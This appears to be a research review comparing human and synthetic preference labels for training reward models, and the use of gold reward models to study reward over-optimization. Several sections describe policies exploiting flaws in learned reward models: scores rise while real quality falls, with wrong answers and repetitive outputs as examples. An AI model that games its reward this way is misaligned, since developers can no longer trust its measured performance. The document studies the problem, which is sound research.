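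Using agreement between annotators raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training. It also matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs, although measuring agreement requires several annotations of each pair. Annotators' own statements of preference strength added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers attribute the small gain to noise in these statements and an uneven split between slight and clear preferences, which left fewer useful comparisons. Four votes are also a rough measure, since their average has a standard error of 0.23 when the true share is 0.7. A teacher's soft label has no sampling error, so experiments with one may overstate how much people's reports of preference strength would help.

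## Studies that compared human and synthetic labels

The most direct way to find out whether synthetic labels can replace human ones is to run the same experiment with both, but researchers rarely do this. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of work on preference-based learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves. Such tests also tend to cover only the new method, so they can't show whether its advantage over older methods holds with human labels.

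Most studies comparing human and synthetic labels use simulated robots or games, and their synthetic labels come from a scripted teacher. The main comparison for language models uses prompted models as annotators. None of these studies used labels from a teacher reward model, so their results apply to such labels only by analogy.

### Scripted teachers and crowds on the same task

Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents on both human and synthetic labels. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) write in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* that the results depended on the task and that the earlier study didn't examine why. They studied the question more closely with a simulated walking robot that had to learn to stand, walk or run.

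In each of ten feedback rounds, the learning algorithm picked 200 pairs of clips, 50 people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. People could prefer either clip, call the two equal or answer "cannot tell". The algorithm trained on 100 of the labelled pairs from each round, and after the last round it continued for another 310,000 steps without new labels. For comparison, other agents learned from a scripted teacher that made no errors.

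The researchers scored each agent by the simulation's own reward, divided by what an agent trained directly on that reward had earned at the same stage. A score of 1 therefore means that learning from preferences cost nothing. The averages over ten runs were:

| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round, on identical pairs | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
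| Full training, up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full training, after the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Only the one-round experiment compares two sets of labels for the same pairs. In full training, an agent's behaviour determines which clips the next round contains, so the two groups of agents soon produced different data.

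In the one-round experiment, human labels produced better agents than scripted labels on all three tasks, although the two sets of labels matched on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Part of the mismatch comes from ties, because the crowd called some pairs equal, while the scripted teacher does so only when two clips have exactly the same total reward, which never happened. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these ties are why the human labels did better. This fits *B-Pref*, where a teacher that labelled close pairs as ties was more useful than a flawless one for training a robot to walk.

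They also conclude that agents can perform similarly even when human and synthetic labels don't agree closely. They cite running, which had the lowest agreement and the smallest gap in performance. This is weak evidence, because even an agent trained on the true reward takes a long time to learn to run and would still perform poorly after 30,000 steps. At that point, agents trained on either kind of label scored near 1.

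After the last round of feedback, robots trained on scripted labels began to outperform those trained on human labels, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues think that people can no longer guide a robot well once its behaviour comes close to the goal. Their measurements only partly support this. Agreement among the annotators rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which suggests that the later comparisons were easier. Agreement with the scripted labels fell in the last two rounds for walking but rose slightly for the other two tasks. The gap also opened when new labels stopped, so another possible explanation is that reward models trained on human labels worked less well over a long stretch of training without corrections.

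The reward function that produced the scripted labels also scored every agent, which complicates the comparison. If the crowd wanted slightly different behaviour, an agent that learned exactly that behaviour would score lower. The agent that learned to walk from human labels actually ran, with both feet leaving the ground. Human judges could have compared the finished robots directly to show which one people preferred, but the researchers relied on the simulation's reward. Because this scoring favours the scripted teacher, the early lead of the human labels is the more surprising of the two results.

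Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether cleaner human labels work better. They trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement among annotators, on the 100 with the least, and on 100 chosen at random:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

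Random pairs gave clearly better results than high-agreement pairs in walking, and better results by a smaller margin in standing. Pairs on which nearly everyone agrees may be so easy that the reward model learns little from them. A study that keeps only confident labels could lose useful information in the same way.

### Other tasks and another way of keeping score

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Uni-RLHF*. They collected preferences on recorded behaviour from about 100 crowdworkers, trained a reward model on those preferences, and used it to attach rewards to the recordings. They then trained an agent on the recordings alone, so the agent never generated new clips for anyone to judge. They repeated the process with scripted labels and with the task's true reward, usually with three runs of each.

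In each of five Atari games, crowd labels produced a higher average score than scripted labels, with 2,000 labelled pairs per game. The difference was smaller than the variation between runs in Boxing, Enduro and Pong, although Yuan and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent. It was clearer in Breakout, where the average score was 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones. The researchers suspect that people notice details that the game's score doesn't reflect. For example, a person might give credit for returning the ball, which earns no points until the ball hits a brick.

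The driving tasks are especially useful because success was measured as the share of attempts the agent completed, which is separate from the reward function that generated the scripted labels. That function combined eight factors, and its designers had put considerable work into it.

| Driving task | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
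| Cutting in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 63% | 71% |

On the left turn, agents trained on people's preferences did better than agents trained directly on the hand-designed reward. A study that measured only how much of this reward the agents collected could have missed the improvement. These figures are rough because each condition had only three runs, but they show why the choice of measure can determine which labels look better.

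The crowd labels were also cleaner than most. Yuan and colleagues gave each worker five worked examples with explanations, checked some answers against experts' judgments and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on the left turn, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The competitive results therefore don't show how well labels from an ordinary crowd would have worked.

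### Whether the better method stays better

Metcalf and colleagues say that, until the final round, conclusions drawn from synthetic labels are likely to hold for human ones. But they trained only one learning method, and methods researchers usually want to know whether one method beats another. Testing whether synthetic and human labels agree on that requires training at least two methods, each on both kinds of label.

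The results of Yuan and colleagues allow such a test. They used two designs for the reward model, a simple feed-forward network and a transformer, which can take earlier moments of a clip into account. They combined each design with three algorithms for learning from recordings, called IQL, CQL and TD3BC. The table gives average scores, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour:

| Tasks | Algorithm | Scripted, simple | Scripted, transformer | Crowd, simple | Crowd, transformer |
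|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | IQL | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| Locomotion | CQL | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| Locomotion | TD3BC | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| Mazes | IQL | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| Mazes | CQL | 29.3 | 45.6 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
| Mazes | TD3BC | 28.4 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Robot hand | IQL | 53.5 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Robot hand | CQL | 42.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
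| Robot hand | TD3BC | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The transformer leads in four of the nine rows with scripted labels and in eight with crowd labels. Several of these leads are tiny, but in locomotion with TD3BC, the simple network leads by 11.5 points with scripted labels and the transformer leads by 19.9 points with crowd labels. Yuan and colleagues favour the transformer based on the crowd results, though the scripted results alone would have given little reason to choose it. They suggest that it picks out key events much as people do.

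Methods separated by larger gaps were more likely to keep their order when crowd labels replaced scripted ones. In the mazes and the robot-hand tasks, IQL led the other two algorithms by at least 11 points with scripted labels, whichever reward model it used, and it still led by at least 6 with crowd labels. In locomotion, where IQL and TD3BC were closer, the switch to crowd labels changed the leader for both reward models.

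The same crowd labels gave a less encouraging result in a study of active learning, in which an algorithm selects the next pair to be labeled so that it learns more from each label. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. With 60 synthetic labels per task, three of the methods learned significantly faster from selected pairs than from random ones, but none did with the human labels from Yuan and colleagues.

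Zhou and Biyik drew the synthetic labels in this study from the Bradley-Terry model, so about 5% to 15% were wrong. They suspect the problem with the crowd labels is that workers wanted different things, which a method designed for a single annotator can't represent. Another possible cause is that the algorithms had fewer pairs to choose from with the crowd labels. A program can label any pair, so with synthetic labels they could choose from 150,000, whereas people had judged only a fixed set.

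The measure may also have contributed. Zhou and Biyik scored reward models by the probability they assigned to held-out labels, and none did well on the crowd's labels. When people disagree about many of the pairs, even a perfect model does only slightly better than guessing on this measure, so there is little room for any method to stand out.

Whatever the cause, the result casts doubt on using synthetic feedback to measure how many labels a method needs, a use that Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues accept. Choosing questions well reduced the number of labels needed when a program answered them, but not when a crowd did.

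One comparison did find the same ranking of two methods with human and synthetic labels. Kharyal and colleagues developed R4, which learns from ratings of single clips, and compared it with an earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL). RbRL assigns each rating its own fixed range of predicted reward. R4 takes one clip with each rating, ranks the clips by predicted reward and penalizes differences from the order of the human ratings.

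With simulated ratings, which a program assigned according to the clips' true rewards, R4 learned faster or reached higher final scores than RbRL on three tasks. The researchers then asked eight people to rate clips, using as many grades as they liked, and trained on 100 ratings per person for each task. In this human study, a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target had a final average score of −27.7 with R4 and −44.6 with RbRL, where closer to zero is better. A one-legged hopping robot scored 1,410 with R4 and 724 with RbRL. Only the arm task was in both the human study and the matching simulated one, so the evidence that the ranking carried over to human ratings comes from two methods on one task.

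People's ratings differed from the simulated ones in several ways. Participants used between 4 and 12 grades, left some grades almost empty and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. Yet R4 did only slightly worse with their ratings than with simulated ones. Kharyal and colleagues offer a reason in an analysis of noisy ratings. Let c be the rating that a clip receives, μ the average rating it would get over many attempts, and R̂ the rank that the reward model predicts. The expected error is

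E[(R̂ − c)²] = (R̂ − μ)² + Var(c)

The second term doesn't depend on the reward model, so the best prediction is μ. R4 can therefore learn the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. This is a weaker requirement than marginal unbiasedness, which fixes the values of those averages as well as their order. The analysis leaves out the effect of rating noise on which clips R4 compares with each other.

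The participants' instructions for the hopping robot ranked falling immediately as worst, then a brief attempt to stand, then a single hop, with several hops in a row as best. At least three of the eight participants had expertise in reinforcement learning. Metcalf and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues also described good performance to their annotators. Such descriptions bring people's judgments closer to the task's reward function, and therefore to a scripted teacher. They are harder to write for a chatbot's answers because nobody has a reward function to describe.

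### The ranking of methods for language models

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm for methods research, so they tested whether it ranks methods in the same order as people do. They trained models on 10,000 pairs labelled by their simulated annotators and had simulated annotators judge the models' responses. Then they repeated both steps with human crowdworkers. They scored each model by its win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which the judge preferred the model's response to one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

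They report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of results, where 1 would mean an identical order. This figure includes models such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which the researchers didn't train. The simulated and human results for those models differed only in the judge, so those results provide no evidence about training on synthetic labels. Without those models, the correlation is 0.94.

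Two of the remaining six models learned only from example responses, without any preference labels. That leaves four methods that learned from preferences. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy on the reward model's scores. Best-of-n draws 1,024 responses to each instruction and returns the one with the highest score. Expert iteration trains the policy on responses selected in this way. Binary FeedME skips the reward model and trains on the preferred response in each pair. The table shows their win rates next to that of the model all four started from:

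| Method | Simulated win rate | Change from start | Human win rate | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | +10.1 | 55.1% | +10.8 |
| Best-of-n | 45.0% | +8.3 | 50.7% | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | +5.2 | 45.7% | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | −0.1 | 37.9% | −6.4 |
| Starting model | 36.7% | | 44.3% | |

The four methods rank in the same order in simulation and with human raters. A random order would match the human one 1 time in 24, so the agreement is good evidence, but much weaker than it seems from the correlation of 0.98. The effect sizes matched less closely. Expert iteration looked clearly useful in simulation, but its improvement with human raters was within the margin of error. Binary FeedME looked harmless in simulation, but human raters judged that it made the model worse.

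Dubois and colleagues found that the ranking depended on the noise they had added by reversing a quarter of the simulated labels. When they used a single GPT-4 prompt without added noise for both labelling and judging, best-of-n did far better than PPO, the opposite of the human result. The win rates also kept improving however hard the researchers optimized against the reward model, whereas they eventually fell with human labels and with the full simulator, and most of the difference came from the reversed labels.

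They call this noise unbiased because it doesn't change which response the annotators prefer on average. By the stricter standard of marginal unbiasedness, it is biased. If 70% of the original labels favour the first response, the share after reversing a quarter of them is

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6

The reversals move every preference halfway toward an even split. The full simulator's labels therefore matched the simulated annotators' own preferences less closely, but they were more useful for comparing methods.

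Dubois and colleagues report that the best strength for PPO's penalty on drifting from the starting model differed between simulated and human feedback, partly because the reward models' scores had different scales. The comparison was also fairly narrow. The researchers chose 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' own judgments more than 70% of the time. The instructions were simple, and every trained model started from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. Both the workers and the simulated annotators preferred longer responses, and this shared bias would make the two rankings more alike.

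### What language models expect readers to like

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used readers' votes on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit answers as human judgments, rather than paying crowdworkers to compare two responses. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions and sorted the answers to each question into four levels of popularity. They compared answers only within a question, which reduced the effect of some questions attracting far more readers than others.

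They then asked language models to write answers aimed at each of the four levels. When aiming for higher levels, the models added claims, evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Among real answers, popularity was more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning.

To measure the mismatch, the researchers had a language model score every answer for logic, emotion and expression. They trained a predictor on the models' own answers to infer the intended level of popularity from these scores, then applied it to real answers. For the four model families they tested, the predictions' correlation with real popularity was between −0.10 and −0.04. The predictor identified the most popular answer about 25% of the time, the same as guessing at random among four answers.

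The models' judgments of which answers are popular may therefore be internally consistent but useless for predicting readers' votes. A teacher reward model could have the same problem and pass it on to its student.

The evidence for this is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues studied how models write, and a model might be better at judging finished answers than at writing them on request. Votes are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a joke can get more votes than a correct answer. In a separate test, the researchers removed and rewrote over-explained passages in the models' answers, and human judges preferred the edited answers to comparable real ones 67.4% of the time. Better editing may explain this preference, but people may also choose differently in a side-by-side comparison than when they vote on a website. If so, a teacher could match one kind of human judgment but not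 the other.

### Agreement, performance and ranking

Researchers can judge synthetic labels by how often they match human labels, how well a model trained on them performs, and whether they rank methods in the same order as human labels would. The same labels can do well on one measure and poorly on another, even within one study.

Dubois and colleagues provide an example. Their single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three human annotators about 65% of the time, close to the 66% that another person achieved. The 13 simulated annotators also reached 65% before the researchers reversed any labels. Reversing a quarter of them should lower this to about 58%, since 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.575. People also judged PPO models trained on each kind of label:

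| Labels used for training | Expected or measured agreement | Human win rate | Same order as people for PPO and best-of-n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66% | 55% | Yes, by definition |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 50% | No |
| 13 annotators, a quarter of labels reversed | 58% | 43% | Yes |

The noisy labels were better for comparing methods because they ranked them correctly. However, they had the lowest agreement with people and trained the worst model, which did no better than the model it started from, which scored 44%. GPT-4 labels were the better choice for training a good chatbot.

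Agreement rates are a poor predictor of a reward model's performance because they count every mismatch equally. Wu's two sets of labels, each partly reversed, agreed with the originals equally often, but only one set ruined the reward model.

Performance and ranking come apart for a different reason. Suppose methods A and B score S_A and S_B with synthetic labels, and write δ_A and δ_B for how much each score changes with human labels. The difference between the methods with human labels is then

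(S_A − S_B) + (δ_A − δ_B)

If human labels raise or lower both methods' scores equally, the gap between them doesn't change and the ranking stays the same, however large the change in scores. The ranking reverses when human labels raise the weaker method's score, relative to the stronger one's, by more than the original gap. In the locomotion tasks with TD3BC, crowd labels lowered the simple network's score by 22.9 points and raised the transformer's by 8.4, so the simple network went from leading by 11.5 points to trailing by 19.9. In AlpacaFarm, the change to human labels and human judges raised PPO's win rate by 8.3 points and best-of-n's by 5.7, so PPO's lead grew from 1.8 points to 4.4.

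A comparison of human and synthetic labels that uses only one method, like that of Metcalf and colleagues, measures only one δ. It can show that the method performs worse with human labels, but not whether other methods would lose as much performance.

Researchers usually choose a teacher reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench, which is a form of label agreement. This may be sensible for building a product, but it could lead to the wrong choice for methods research, because a more accurate teacher can still favour methods that do worse with human labels.

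## Gold reward models in studies of over-optimization

A reward model that ranks ordinary responses well can fail once developers train a policy to raise its score. The responses improve at first, but later the policy produces text that scores highly for reasons unrelated to quality, and the responses stop improving or get worse. Researchers observed this over-optimization with human raters before they studied it with gold reward models.

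### Over-optimization measured with people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of summaries, then optimized several policies against an early version of it, varying the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Human labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse even as the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually, its predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences.

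The same study tested ROUGE, a formula that measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference text. When ROUGE was used to pick the best of many summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when a reward model was used. ROUGE matched the labellers' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only on examples, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback. A measure can therefore agree less with people when the texts it judges change.

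These experiments show that over-optimization occurs when people are the judges. They are less informative about how its onset depends on the size of the reward model or the amount of data, because testing each additional model size or dataset size requires new human judgments. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the training set alone.

### The gold-model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided this cost by using labels from a gold reward model. The researchers trained student reward models on 90,000 of the 100,000 labelled pairs, then optimized a policy against one student at a time, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. They scored the resulting responses with the gold model to measure what the optimization had achieved.

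They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 10 responses has a divergence of 1.4, and the best of 1,000 has 5.9. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, the researchers found that two formulas fitted the average gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

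Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can depend on the student. Roughly, α describes how fast R rises at the start, and β describes how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Setting the slope to zero gives the turning point, which is d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

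The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they think it probably fails for policies very close to the starting one.

Larger students had a smaller β, so policies could diverge further before quality declined. Students trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

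They also considered why quality falls at all. Suppose the student's score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. A response with student score x then has an expected gold score of

x × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, a response that the student scores at 2 has an expected gold score of 1. This noise makes high student scores overestimates, but the expected gold score still rises with the student score. The measured gold scores fell, so the researchers concluded that something else was involved, most likely the policy's move to responses unlike those in the student's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond a certain length.

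### What the gold score leaves out

An example from the appendix shows both the decline and a weakness of the gold score. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the student has 12 million parameters.

| Responses drawn | Response with the highest student score | Student score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
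| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between 10 and 100 draws, a wrong answer with a higher student score replaced the right one, and the gold score fell. At 30,000 draws, the selected answer was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the correct answer, a sponge. The study's definition counts this as an improvement, even though the answer is wrong. The researchers note that single questions don't follow the average trend closely, so the example doesn't show how often the gold model is wrong.

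"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measures the mismatch between a student reward model and the labels it learned from. It doesn't capture the mismatch between those labels and what people actually want, as when labellers reward a robot hand that only appears to grasp a ball. The paper describes this as its main limitation. It adds that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models' errors may be substantially correlated, and that the models it studied were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

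*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences. The study used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, so it extends the formula to more algorithms but doesn't show that it holds for human ratings.

### How far a given amount of data allows optimization to go

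The 2022 formulas include no term for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, their law is

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

The idea comes from picking the best of several random draws. If N responses have independent, normally distributed rewards, the best is expected to be about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. A divergence budget of K allows roughly as much selection as choosing among e^K responses. The number of comparisons sets a separate limit, because M pairs contain at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest. The tighter limit determines the gain, so a developer with more data can allow more divergence, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

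Suppose data is the tighter limit and a developer goes from 600 comparisons to 300,000. The predicted gain is multiplied by

√(log 300,000 / log 600) = √(12.61 / 6.40) = 1.40

Collecting 500 times as much data therefore raises the predicted gain by 40%. The last doubling, from 150,000 to 300,000, adds only about 3%.

These figures depend on constants that the short version of the law omits. The full upper bound, with σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, is

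gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and K is large, the same increase in data raises the bound by 84%. If K is fixed at 8 and the short law is taken literally, the gain stops growing at about 3,000 comparisons and rises by only 12%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and Qwen3 students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the students on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. The largest n corresponds to a divergence of 8, yet the fitted curve keeps rising well past 3,000 comparisons. The law therefore describes how the gain grows, but researchers can't use it to find the right divergence for a particular dataset.

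When the labels always followed the gold score, the curve a + b√log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gains (R²). R² fell to between 95% and 96% when the researchers drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, and a curve in log M without the square root then fitted about equally well. Each fit used only ten points. The 40% in the example follows from the simplified law, which omits the intercept a, and was not measured.

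Aouad and colleagues describe their experiment as a "real-world annotation setup". They took only the prompts from a dataset of human preferences collected through LMArena, a site where real users compare chatbots' answers. They then had a Qwen3 model write new responses and labelled all 300,000 pairs by gold score. The phrase is misleading as a description of annotation by people, though it is defensible if it means that a large model labels data for smaller ones, which developers do in practice. The experiment with random labels is closer to human annotation, but the evidence for the square root is weakest in that experiment. The researchers list tests with human preferences and with actual policy training as future work.

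### A gold model trained on readers' votes

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, based their gold model more directly on people's behaviour. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The model reads both stories and names the better one, without scoring each. On held-out pairs, its choice matched the votes 79% of the time. They then used it to relabel other story pairs and trained students of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the new labels.

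Some students answered immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning students agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. Raychev and colleagues then used the students to train policies, sampling two new stories at a time and training on the student's choice. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the immediate-answer student produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. Agreement with the gold model on existing stories therefore poorly predicted how useful a student was for training.

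One run with a reasoning student shows over-optimization clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, the student's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Only the directions of these changes can be compared, because the two ratings are on different scales.

Raychev and colleagues raise the untested hypothesis that their gold model might favor the immediate-answer students. The gold model also answers immediately, and it belongs to the Qwen3 family, as do all the students. As a policy's stories become less like Reddit's, these judges might fall back on the preferences of the models they started from. The immediate-answer students would then have an advantage under this gold model that readers might not confirm. The researchers had another model judge 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred those from the immediate-answer side in 42, which doesn't settle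 the question. That model was also from the Qwen3 family.

The stories are another reason for caution, because in one setting 94% of the outputs from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint had the same opening line. A judge that is shown two stories at a time can't easily penalize this repetition, but a person who read several would soon notice it.

### Why a known target justifies the method

Despite these problems, over-optimization is the easiest use of a gold model to defend. The question is how far a learned reward departs from its target, and human judgments can only estimate that target. If a policy wins about 60% of human comparisons, measuring that rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes

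0.24 / 0.01² = 2,400

comparisons, for a single point on a single curve. Aouad and colleagues had gold scores for 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, more than a million in all, and could reuse them for every student.

Because gold labels are consistent, they also help to identify the cause of over-optimization. The labels in the 2022 experiment contained no fatigue, changes of mind or disagreement between annotators, and quality still fell, so over-optimization does not require inconsistent labelling. As derived earlier, training on teacher labels is distillation, and a student with unlimited data and capacity would recover the gold model's preferences. The gap between the student and the gold model must therefore come from limits on what the student learned. Students trained on human preferences have the same limits, and the human results of Stiennon and colleagues show the same rise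 and fall in quality.

However, an imperfect reward doesn't always produce that shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a student whose score is the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every response correctly, so picking the best from a larger set of responses never lowers expected quality. The paper also cites theoretical work in which quality declines from the start, or declines and then improves. The outcome depends on whether the student's errors favour the responses that optimization selects.

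### What the curves leave open about people

The fitted constants belong to a particular gold model, and the human turning point can lie elsewhere. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which is the best of about 1,400 responses. Now suppose the optimization also exploits an error in the gold model itself, which lowers quality as people see it by a further 0.05d². The human gain is then

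d(1 − 0.25d)

and peaks at d = 2, the best of about 150 responses. A developer who relied on the gold curve would draw nearly ten times too many responses, though the cost would be only about 6% of the achievable human gain. With a missing term of 0.2d², people would see no improvement at all over the starting policy at the point where the gold score is highest.

Whether quality declines can depend on the source of the labels. In AlpacaFarm, quality eventually fell with human labels but kept rising when a single GPT-4 prompt did all the labelling and judging. Later summaries can lose the distinction between human and model labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the 2022 result as concerning "the gap between proxy and true reward", but the "true reward" in that experiment was another model's score.

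Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, studied the beginning of the curve with human ratings. They used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They then calculated how the average human rating changes as items with high proxy scores receive more weight. For small divergences K, they derive

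gain ≈ A√K + BK

With d = √K, this is the best-of-n formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β. The approximation holds for almost any proxy near the starting point, so the resemblance doesn't validate the gold constants.

Estimates of A and B from 30% of the items predicted the gains on the rest fairly well, and including B reduced the average error by 6% to 34%. But the tests stopped at a divergence of K = 0.1, while even choosing the better of two responses usually gives about 0.19, and the gold-model curves extend to about 10. The estimates of B were also imprecise, with 25% to 53% of the uncertainty intervals including zero. Since the turning point of such a curve depends on B, it can't be located from these ratings, and Choi and colleagues explicitly don't treat a negative B as a forecast of decline.

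They also trained one language model and measured the result with a separate reward model. The gain was about half of what ideal reweighting achieved at the same divergence. Aouad and colleagues used the same kind of reweighting to approximate reinforcement learning, so an actual training run might gain less than their curves suggest.

Errors that a gold model shares with its students are harder to deal with, because they count as successes in the experiment. If both score confident or long answers too highly, the policy learns to write them and the gold score rises. The 2022 study used the GPT-3 architecture for both its gold model and its students, and Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 for all their models. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model from a different family than their students, which removes one source of shared error, but the students still learn the gold model's mistakes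 from its labels.

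## Checks that show whether a result carries over to people

An experiment with teacher labels can settle some questions about reward learning by itself, while others need new human data. How much they need depends on what the researchers claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A method works on labels with stated properties | Teacher labels that have those properties, plus controls for noise that the labelling rule adds |
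| Method A beats method B at learning from people | Both methods trained on human labels and judged by people |
| A method saves a given share of labels | Results at several dataset sizes, with human labels |
| People should answer in a certain format | People assigned at random to different formats |

Labels from a teacher reward model are enough to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion about finer unbiased labels, but ranking two methods for use with people requires more evidence. In *Uni-RLHF*, one method led another by 11.5 points with scripted labels but trailed it with crowd labels.

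Claims about how many labels a method saves are even more fragile. Suppose accuracy rises by two points each time the number of labels doubles. A method that adds two points with teacher labels would save half the labels. If it adds only one point with human labels, it saves 1 − 2^(−1/2), or about 29%. The method still helps, but a developer who had budgeted for half the labels would need about 40% more than planned.

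No teacher can show how people respond to a different answer format, but testing this with people needn't be expensive. Researchers could take 2,700 pairs and have one person label each pair on a two-grade scale and another on a three-grade scale. If the labels are about as noisy as random rounding makes them for a pair with z = 0.7, the difference between the two average labels has a standard error of one percentage point. At AlpacaFarm's rate for human labels, the labels would cost about $1,600. In the analysis, researchers should treat the response that a teacher prefers as the first in every pair. Otherwise, a shift towards ties would cancel out across pairs, and biased labels could look unbiased.

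### Controls that need only a teacher

Relabelling a dataset can leave the baseline with worse labels than the researchers started with. They can check for this by training one student on the original labels. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, this would have shown how much of the gain came from undoing noise that their own sampling had added. If people gave the original labels, this student also shows whether the method works on real ratings.

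Training two more students helps separate a new method's benefit from that of ordinary distillation. One learns from the teacher's soft labels and the other from its plain ordering, in which the higher-scoring response always wins. A third can learn from the same ordering with every label softened to 0.7. Suppose benchmark accuracy is 76% with randomly sampled choices, 80% with the plain ordering, 81% with the softened ordering and 82% with soft labels. Of the six points gained, four then come from removing reversed labels, one from limiting the reward gaps and one from knowing how strong each preference is. If a method for graded labels does no better than the plain ordering, it has probably gained nothing from the grades.

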